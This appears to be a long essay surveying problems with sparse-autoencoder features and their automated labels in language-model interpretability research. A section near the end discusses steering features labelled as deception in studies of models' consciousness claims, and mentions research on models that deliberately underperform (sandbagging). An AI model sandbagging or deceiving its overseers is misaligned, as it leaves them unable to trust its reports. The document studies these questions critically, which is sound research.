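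If a feature doesn't activate on an example, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model's concept excludes the example. If the transit feature did not activate on some famous bridge, a feature for that bridge might be supplying the transit component instead.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues more generally that an optimal dictionary can't contain a "labrador" feature that fires only when a "dog" feature is also firing, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. On this account, absorption is just splitting with a leftover category, such as "dogs of no listed breed". Dorrell also shows that, with enough features, some optimal dictionary gives every datapoint its own feature, so splitting has no natural stopping point. The proofs concern an idealised form of dictionary learning, but the rule about pairs of features also held for all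 of the roughly 14 million pairs that Dorrell checked in a GPT-2 SAE on its training data.

One SAE feature responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text and to nested indentation in computer code. In a collection that mixed the two, it would look like a strange feature that spans unrelated categories, but the more likely explanation is that the SAE was being used on text unlike its training data.

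The number of features allowed to be active per token also affects a feature's scope. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the chance that a general feature fired alongside a related specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99 as more features were active per token. They describe this as a progression from absorption to proper nesting to polysemanticity.

### Whether any dictionary size is the right one

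*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Small sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out some information, as well as combining several concepts into one feature. Researchers tested for missing information by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counted it twice. In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature SAE had no close counterpart in a 768-feature SAE, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

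Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can use one feature for a combination of simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active. This is sparser, but "blue square" is not a more basic unit than "blue" and "square".

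To see whether real features were combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It broke each direction into an average of about four parts, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304 possible parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, while random guessing would score 20%.

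This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the feature directions. The unexplained variance could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Breaking a direction into parts also does not show that the model uses the parts separately. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

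### Different features from different random seeds

Even with the size fixed, an SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

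A feature can have a clear, accurate label and still be absent from another training run. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in an automated test, compared with an average of 0.72. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

The overlap between SAEs fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was greater for SAEs trained with a penalty on activation strength, like the one applied to Sonnet, than for TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero.

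In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) traced part of this disagreement to massive activations, which are unusually large values that appear in a few dimensions of a language model at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, these values were so large that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

A TopK SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild such a direction. It could reconstruct the arrow (10, 0) with one horizontal feature, or with two slanted features that contribute (5, 2) and (5, −2), whose vertical parts cancel. Different seeds produce different slanted features. Removing one of the pair leaves a vertical part that harms the model's predictions, so these features look very important. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most harm had no match in another run, compared with about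 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards largely fixed this. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44–68% of features recurred even after the correction. Massive activations therefore explain the instability of the features that looked most important, but many ordinary features are unstable for some other reason.

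The finding also complicates causal tests. Across four models, removing only the part of a top feature that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage. A large effect on the model can therefore come from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE, even if the feature represents nothing.

### SAEs on untrained networks

A network with random weights has no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and used the labels to judge which tokens would activate them. The scores for the trained and randomised versions were often similar, especially for the largest model,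 so the test couldn't reliably detect whether a model had learned anything. It can detect a complete lack of structure, since scores dropped to near chance when each token's input was replaced with fresh noise.

Features from randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few, at every depth, while those from trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, and the SAE also found many single-token features, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, which the team couldn't interpret.

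An untrained network can easily produce a convincing feature for the word "tunnel". It is much less likely to produce one that covers trains, ferries and aqueducts, because those have no token in common. For features that span categories, a high label score alone can't show that the network learned the grouping.

### The deflationary conclusion

Base64 has one feature in one dictionary and three in another, no dictionary size is uniquely correct, and training with another seed would give a partly different set of features. These results suggest a deflationary view, on which there is no fact about whether a feature is one concept or two, only more and less useful ways to divide up the activations.

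Paulo and Belrose come close to the view that nothing settles which units a model truly uses. They regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of those units, and they expect any category to divide into further categories. But the strong version of this view needs a further argument. Different SAEs find different units, which shows that SAEs don't settle the question, but something else might.

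### Features that recur

One reply is that the disagreement is concentrated in features that matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near the average. Many recurred in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. (They matched features by decoder direction alone, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, and used a smaller dictionary.)

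The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones. Even when the team compensated by removing four unstable features for every stable one, removing the unstable ones had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features' labels were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, against 11.3% for stable features. Delisle and Tan likewise found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence over all features. The relationship reversed only at the very top of their ranking, where the most important features recurred least.

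Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differed. The runs seem to detect the same structure but divide it into different features. This counters the claim that unstable features are pure noise, but the deflationary view is still right about those features, since how the shared region is divided depends on the seed.

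The disagreement should vanish under certain conditions. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistency, proves that two TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scaling of its features. The proof requires minimal reconstruction error, suitable feature directions and enough varied data. The low agreement in practice suggests that real SAEs often fail to meet these conditions.

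The most ambitious reply is that basic features do exist. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* "atoms" from a fixed list. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer features per input, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. Their intuition is that someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair, but would then struggle to describe a tree on its own.

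The proof can't show that atoms exist, so its predictions were tested on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Broad features that vanished as SAEs grew could also return in still larger ones, as a feature for words starting with "a" did. That effect disappeared when the small SAEs were allowed as many active features as the large ones, which suggests that splitting often results from setting the limit on active features too low.

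This seems to contradict Dorrell's result that splitting never has to stop, probably because the two training objectives penalise different things. Dorrell's objective penalises all activity, so replacing two active features with one always helps. Peng and colleagues' objective only limits the number of active features, so below that limit, merging "animal" into "dog" gains nothing. The two results are therefore compatible, but they mean that whether a broad feature survives depends partly on which objective the researcher chooses.

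Peng and colleagues also traced a spanning feature through this process. In a 4,096-feature SAE, one feature fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest SAE had separate features for the devices and the films. The original feature had combined topics that shared little more than a word, whereas the base64 feature split into varieties of one recognisable thing. Splitting in a larger dictionary therefore can't show whether a feature mixed unrelated topics or covered a single category.

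### Concepts as sets

Zhang and colleagues treat concepts as sets of inputs, so researchers can measure how well a feature matches a human concept. Splitting means that a broad set is roughly the union of several narrow sets that barely overlap. Absorption means that part of a specific concept's set lies outside the set for the general concept, which should contain all of it.

A concept also doesn't need its own feature, because several broad features can pick it out by all firing at once. On artificial data, Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate a concept surrounded by others. The best single feature had an F1 score of 0.405 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while seven features together reached 0.887. Whether a feature is one concept or two therefore depends on which sets of inputs the whole dictionary can pick out.

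In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the feature that best covered a given first letter closely matched that letter only 5% of the time. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". It seemed to track something like "b near the start", a reasonable category but not the one researchers were testing for.

If the "starts with S" feature really covers "s near the start", some of the apparent gaps attributed to absorption may be boundaries with another of the SAE's categories. One neighbouring feature covered the fragment "st", including in "estanding", which doesn't start with S. In 99.99% of the absorption cases examined, neither feature's set contained the other's, contrary to the simple picture of a specific concept inside a general one.

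The account makes scope measurable, but only relative to a particular dictionary and body of text, because another SAE would give different sets. It therefore doesn't refute the deflationary view as a claim about how many features there are.

The choice of dictionary explains a feature's scope much better than it explains whether the model treats two things alike. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training never uses information about what the model later does with the activations, so any pattern in the features' later effects must come from the model. In base64 text, their model predicts nearly the same tokens after a digit as after a letter, except that it expects fewer digits after a digit. This is true whether the dictionary has one base64 feature or three.

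## Labels that misdescribe a feature

Once researchers have chosen a dictionary, they usually know each feature only by its label. That label can make a narrow feature look broad or a broad one look narrow.

### How automated labelling works

The explainer, the language model that writes the label, usually receives only the 10 or 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the tokens where the feature fires marked. Another language model, the scorer, then uses the label to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the label's score depends on how accurate those predictions are.

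*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes three common versions of the scoring step. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In fuzzing, the scorer is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. In detection, it is given an unmarked passage and judges whether anything in it fits the description.

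Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a body of text that mentions bridges 800 times. Mentions of bridges account for 600 of those firings, including the 20 strongest. The explainer is given only those 20, so it labels the feature "bridges".

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Anything else | 400 | The rest of the text | |

The feature has a precision of 60% as a bridge detector, because 600 of its 1,000 firings are on bridges. Its recall is 75%, because it fires on 600 of the 800 bridges. Precision measured on only the top 20 examples would be 100%, and recall can't be measured from them because they include no passages where the feature doesn't fire.

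Suppose a feature labeled "bridges" fires 1,000 times, 600 of them on bridges. The right label depends on the other 400 firings. If they are scattered over unrelated words, "bridges" is a fair name for a noisy feature. If they are all on tunnels and ferries, "bridges" is too narrow, and "crossings" would have a precision of 100%. But if the text mentions 1,600 crossings in all, the recall for "crossings" is only 62.5%, so the broader label has higher precision but lower recall.

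A detection test could easily miss all this. If the test uses the top 20 passages and some random silent ones, a scorer that looks for bridges will get nearly everything right. If it draws its active passages from all 1,000 firings, the scorer will recognise 60% of them and reject nearly all the silent ones, for an average of about 80%. The 200 bridge passages where the feature did not fire hardly affect the score, because in a million passages with at most one bridge or firing each, only about one silent passage in 5,000 would mention a bridge.

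### The BERT interpretability illusion

Researchers knew about the danger of relying on top examples before SAEs became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT, whose last layer summarises a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

Researchers could have labeled neuron 221 confidently from any one of three text collections, but its top sentences followed a different pattern in each. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

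Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four text collections, without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Sets for random directions in BERT's activation space showed a pattern about as often as those for neurons, at 82%.

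Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The top ten sentences in any direction come from one edge of the region, so they tend to be alike. The top ten from another collection come from the edge of a different region and tend to have something else in common. The researchers also list annotator mistakes as a possible cause.

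If the examples for neuron 221 in BERT were pooled, the neuron would look like a feature that spans song meanings, dated events and objects in pockets. This grouping is no evidence that BERT treats these things alike, because random directions produce groupings of this kind too.

Some patterns carried over from one collection of text to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This happened within a single collection for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words they tested, and in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections for 7.4%.

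Some researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a neuron's consistent behaviour is more meaningful when the examples come from a diverse collection, but concedes that the consistency could still be an illusion if the strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### How often labels are wrong

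Much of the recent evidence on wrong labels concerns Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their labels and example passages. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. They then examined 100 descriptions that a judge model had scored as completely different from the Neuronpedia label.

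Researchers attributed 43.5% of the worst disagreements to the original label, which was ambiguous, noisy or wrong. They attributed another 11% to errors by the judge, 18% to features that fired too rarely to describe easily, and about 27% to plain errors by the trained model. These percentages cover only the worst disagreements, so they don't measure how often labels are wrong overall.

One of the disputed features fired on phrases such as "rather than..." and "not...". Neuronpedia labelled it as responding to technical terms related to computation and algorithms, while the trained model described it as responding to phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues favour the trained model's description. Contrasts occur in writing on any subject, so the original label made a very broad feature look specialised.

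Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, 23 had an accurate label, which is 11.5% of the full sample. This was one SAE at one layer, and the result depends on what the inspectors could recognise as a pattern.

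Labels can also be too broad. Meng and colleagues show a feature that Neuronpedia labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever". Another feature's label was "energetic social activities and atmospheres", although its strongest activations were consistently on "lively", in contexts that ranged from debates to music. They selected these cases to illustrate the strengths of their own labelling method. This kind of error may occur because an explainer given "forever" in a dozen different sentences describes what the word means instead of identifying the word itself.

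The "forever" feature mostly detects one word, but its label alone would suggest that it spans eternal love, permanent damage and everlasting life. A researcher relying on the label could then study this feature to find the model's general notion of permanence.

### Features that stay silent when they should fire

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, they also gave the model the feature's automated label, but this made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples they inspected, they suspect the labels were sometimes too general or imprecise.

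Tian and colleagues tested features from an SAE with about a million features on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of their labels, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee good recall, although only about 6% of these features missed at least half of the passages. The sample may favour simple features, since the researchers had to exclude the 79% of the SAE's features that were too rare or didn't fire reliably on shortened passages.

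Average feature sensitivity fell in seven kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) as dictionary size increased. Absorption is one possible reason, because a general feature stops activating on some relevant inputs when a more specific feature activates on them instead.

Human annotators checked whether the new passages were fair tests by comparing 62 that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, close to the 83% for other passages that did activate it.

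The annotators' judgments are good evidence that the writer model produced suitable text, but they depend on what people can distinguish. For the base64 feature that fired only on strings encoding readable text, a writer model might produce random base64 strings. Annotators who didn't decode them would probably call them indistinguishable from the originals, and the feature would get a low sensitivity score because it tracked a distinction that nobody had noticed. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that a feature has arbitrary gaps or that people have misunderstood what it tracks.

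### Many features with one label

A label can be accurate and still not distinguish a feature from others, a problem McCann (2026) calls "descriptive collision". In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann studied 722 hand-labeled features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features.

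The loss can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, and the missing 2.85 are equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The researchers' notes contained some of the missing detail, describing various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages. If someone copies only the label, readers can't tell a feature for plural nouns in algebra from one for plural nouns everywhere.

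Detection tests can't reveal this problem because they examine one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of 101 features equally well, it can score highly for all of them. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of similar features instead. The scorer would see two passages, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and pick the one that fits the label better. If "plural nouns" accurately described both features, the scorer would do no better than chance. McCann has not yet run this test at scale.

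A shared label is a fault only if it omits a difference between the features. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers, and a model may well carry the same information from one layer to the next. McCann reasonably treats such features as distinct mechanisms, but two mechanisms can represent the same thing and should then share a label. McCann's simpler proposal, which divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, would penalise correct labels along with vague ones.

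### Scores that don't require the label

The passages used to test a label can reveal the correct answers. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active passages were 17 tokens long and cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages) of 0.979. The language models that originally scored these labels averaged 0.838.

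The runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the published code. If the marks on inactive passages were actually in random positions, the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880. Another rule that only counts the marks had an accuracy of 0.969, which doesn't depend on their positions.

In a set of simulation tests that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL, the sequences with the strongest activations came first. A rule that predicted activity only on the first five sequences had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for the predictions of GPT-4, which had read the labels. Chen found this rule only after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat inflated.

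These results don't show that language models exploit the shortcuts. In the few fuzzing cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each scorer), the models rarely followed it. Chen also removed the position clue by cutting passages at random places. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, then reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about when features fire, but a high score on the older tests is weak evidence for any particular label.

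### DECODE and the source of a bad label

A label may fail because the feature has no clear pattern or because the explainer missed the pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people distinguish these cases. For each of 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, the system shows 20 example passages and three labels, each written by a different language model. The passages come from all levels of activation, so people don't see only the ones that activate the feature most strongly. The system also shows how closely the labels agree and how well each one scores.

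A researcher works through three stages:

- **Structural soundness** compares pairs of similar features and looks for arbitrary boundaries. For example, one feature fired on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another fired only on "state".
- **Explanation adequacy** asks whether the labels describe what the example passages share.
- **Failure attribution** takes the features with inadequate labels and asks whether the explainers missed a pattern or there was no pattern to find.

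Because nobody can inspect 16,384 features by hand, the researcher judges a small number and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. Three experts each spent about two hours with the system and ended up with these totals:

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels describe the shared pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
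| Missed syntax | The labels omit a pattern in spelling or form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

All three experts put 43% to 46% of the features under "noisy activation", and Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, not the explainers. But each expert's figure is extrapolated from only 16 to 25 judgements made by hand.

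One of the researchers and a language model checked the results by going over the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category. Kim and colleagues compared the categories using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to common and rare categories and has a maximum of 1. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Difficult features were actively selected for inspection, which probably makes the classifier look worse than it is, but its totals are still rough estimates.

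The system improved on automated scores in one respect, recognising noisy features. A version that used the scores alone recognised 10% of these features and called 58% of them well-explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87%, at least by the standard of the researcher who made the reference set.

### Would these methods discard an unfamiliar concept?

The "noisy activation" category depends on whether anyone recognises a pattern. DECODE instructs experts to use it when the examples have no discernible pattern and the three explainers disagree. A feature that represents a concept people lack could easily meet both conditions. Each explainer would describe it with a different familiar word, and the expert would see only a mixed set of passages.

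One expert first judged the labels for feature 10361 inadequate because the explainers had suggested "missing" and few of the passages seemed to match. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well-explained. The expert nearly missed the concept even though absence is familiar to everybody and an explainer had already named it. The concept behind the vertical-rails neuron would be harder to recognize, and a concept without a name would be harder still.

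Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need their own category. That would help, but an expert would still have to decide whether a mixed set of passages contained several concepts or one unfamiliar concept. Mislabeling a feature as noisy could also have serious practical consequences, because Kim and colleagues suggest retraining the SAE to fix noisy features, and researchers who filter them out would never look at them again.

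Meng and colleagues use a stricter filter to choose training data for a model that writes labels directly from feature directions. A language model rates each feature and its existing label on how consistent the activations are, how specific the label is, and how many examples fit the label. Its instructions allow different words to count as consistent if they play the same role, and they keep patterns in punctuation and code from being filtered out. But they require it to reject features that "mix unrelated marked-span meanings/functions", and to give a low score to a label that lists several different meanings, even if every example fits one of them.

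The filter could wrongly reject the transit feature because of its label. If the label were "ferries, tunnels, through-holes", the filter would probably reject the feature as a list of unrelated things. With the label "ways across or through an obstacle", the same feature might pass. Whether the filter keeps a spanning feature may therefore depend on whether an earlier explainer happened to find a phrase that covers everything the feature responds to. If English has no such phrase, the filter would reject the feature whatever its label.

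Filtering out features with bad labels is reasonable for training data, because a model can't learn to write good labels from bad ones. But the features used to test the trained model had passed the same filter. The model's labels for them agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 81% of the time, which provides little evidence about the features that the filter rejected. The judge also counted two labels as agreeing if one was a broader version of the other, as with "bridges" and "transit infrastructure", so the test can't show whether the model's labels are too broad or too narrow.

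Most rejected features may well be noise. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, and DECODE deliberately includes them. SAEs also produce many features that don't recur when researchers retrain the SAE. But neither method lets researchers estimate how many rejected features represent unfamiliar concepts, because both involve judging features by the passages. A better reason to discard a feature would be that it has no consistent effect on what the model does next.

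### The dispute over "deception" features

Labels matter most when a surprising conclusion depends on them. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt investigated why language models sometimes say they are conscious. For this, they chose features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona".

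The researchers first told the model to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. Then they asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. In each trial, they steered two to four of the chosen features at once. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16% when they amplified them.

The model claimed to be conscious less often when researchers amplified features labeled as deception and roleplay. If the labels are right, this is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that was merely playing a conscious character. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be roleplaying when it denies having experiences, though they don't conclude that it is conscious.

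Berg and colleagues' best evidence for the labels comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When they steered the model in the same way on these questions, its truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The difference was in the same direction in 28 of 29 question categories. They take this as a sign that the features track honesty in general. On this view, the features connect whether a model repeats a popular myth with what it says about its own experience, two things that people would not usually group together.

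The first objection to this reading is that the labels may have been generated automatically. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a post on the forum LessWrong about models that deliberately underperform, describes the company Goodfire's list of Llama 3.3 70B features as automatically labelled, and Berg and colleagues also obtained their features through Goodfire. An automated label such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" might mean that the model is being dishonest, or only that the text is about dishonesty, as in a spy novel or a report on fraud. Example passages could easily fit both descriptions, and this reading depends on which one is correct.

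A feature for the topic of deception might also explain the main result. Amplifying it could make the model more cautious about making false claims about itself, so that it denies having experience by default. The TruthfulQA result counts against this, because a more cautious model should have become more truthful. However, that result compares suppression with amplification, so the difference might arise because amplifying the features damages the model, not because suppressing them makes it more honest. The LessWrong post raises the question of whether features related to deception or awareness of being tested work better than random ones at revealing hidden abilities. A comparison with random features would be just as useful here.

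Berg and colleagues discuss another objection, that companies train models to deny being conscious and suppressing the features may simply weaken that training. They reply that the same steering had no systematic effect on violent, sexual or other content that training also discourages. It also produced no claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept. These results make it less likely that the steering weakens training in general, but it could still weaken the specific habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out without testing models that have not had such training.

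They also point out that a model might imitate the way people write about their experiences without representing this as roleplay. Suppressing a genuine roleplay feature would then not stop the imitation, so even if the labels were correct, the model's claims could still provide no evidence about whether it has experiences.

More steering of the same kind is unlikely to settle what the features represent. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering directions for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the SAE features for each concept were among the main components of its direction. This was true at most 0.4% of the time. Berg and colleagues steered with SAE features themselves, so this result doesn't directly test their labels, but it shows that a direction can steer a model towards a concept without matching the feature labelled with that concept.

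The label "deception" is plausible, and the TruthfulQA result gives it some support. A more direct test would compare the features' activity when the model knowingly gives a false answer, when it makes an honest mistake and when it truthfully summarises a story about a liar. If the features fire mainly on the story, they track the topic of deception. If they fire on the knowingly false answer but not on the honest mistake, the label is much more likely to be right. Researchers would also need to steer one feature at a time and measure both truthfulness and claims of experience. Berg and colleagues tested six features individually, and each changed the claims of experience, but they measured truthfulness while steering several features together, so the two effects may come from different features.

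## What makes a grouping one concept

"Ferries, tunnels and through-holes" would be an accurate label for much of what the transit feature responds to, but it is only a list. It gives no reason to think that Sonnet treats the three as one thing. A researcher who claims that a spanning feature represents a single concept needs an argument, which usually goes like this:

1. The feature fires on A and on B.
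2. A and B share a property F, which someone can state without the word "or".
3. The feature fires on new cases of F and not on near misses.
4. The model uses F in the same way in each case.

Therefore, the feature represents F.

For the transit feature, A could be ferries, B tunnels and F "a way past an obstacle". The argument isn't a proof even if all four premises are true, because some other property might accompany F in every text anyone has checked. Williams and colleagues connect this problem to the older philosophical question of what makes a representation stand for cats and not for cat-shaped things. Some theories are based on the inputs that trigger the representation, some on the behaviour it produces, and others on whether the relations among representations match the relations among the things they represent. The argument above uses inputs and behaviour but not these relations.

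### Firing on both things

A feature may fire on two categories only because they share a word, as with the feature for transforms, transformers and the *Transformers* films. Researchers can check for this by testing the feature on passages that have no distinctive words in common, or on passages in different languages.

A harder problem arises when one category appears only among a feature's weak activations, as through-holes do for the transit feature. It is then unclear whether the feature responds to that category at all.

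The fact that a neuron fires on both cats and cars also shows very little by itself. Zhang and colleagues define "detection" as firing on practically every instance of a concept, and point out that one unit can detect several concepts at once. Neuron 4e:55 could detect both in this sense.

### Stating the property without "or"

Any two things share the property of being one or the other, so "cat or car" would describe neuron 4e:55 very well. Banning "or" from descriptions is meant to exclude such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains a similar test that Aristotle proposed for words, in which a word has one meaning if one definition covers every use of it. "Uncle" passes because an uncle is the brother of someone who has a child, while "bank" fails because "financial institution or riverside" is not a real definition.

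But whether a definition needs "or" depends on the vocabulary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the two claims conflict about emeralds first examined after that date.

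Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as an artificial combination just because its definition contains an "or" and a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his argument, which uses a second invented word, "bleen", that swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need an "or" and a date to define "green". A reference to time isn't a reliable sign of a bad concept either. The same encyclopedia's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which refers to a time but can appear in good hypotheses.

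The transit feature has the same problem on a small scale. Rewording "a way across or through an obstacle" as "a way past an obstacle" removes the "or", but it can't turn two concepts into one.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This explains why people prefer "green", but it is a poor guide to a neural network's concepts, because human entrenchment would count against any concept that was new to people, including the chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero. A better guide would be which groupings the model's later layers rely on to make predictions.

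The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a reason not to trust people's sense of what belongs together. Khalidi writes in *Naturalizing Kinds* that Quine thought people start with inborn standards of similarity, which science gradually replaces. Quine wrote that "color is king in our innate quality space" but matters little in the universe at large. Chemists instead compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestry or genes. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that natural selection produced the human sense of similarity, insofar as it helps people predict things. A language model's groupings come from training to predict text, so they could be useful for prediction without looking natural to people.

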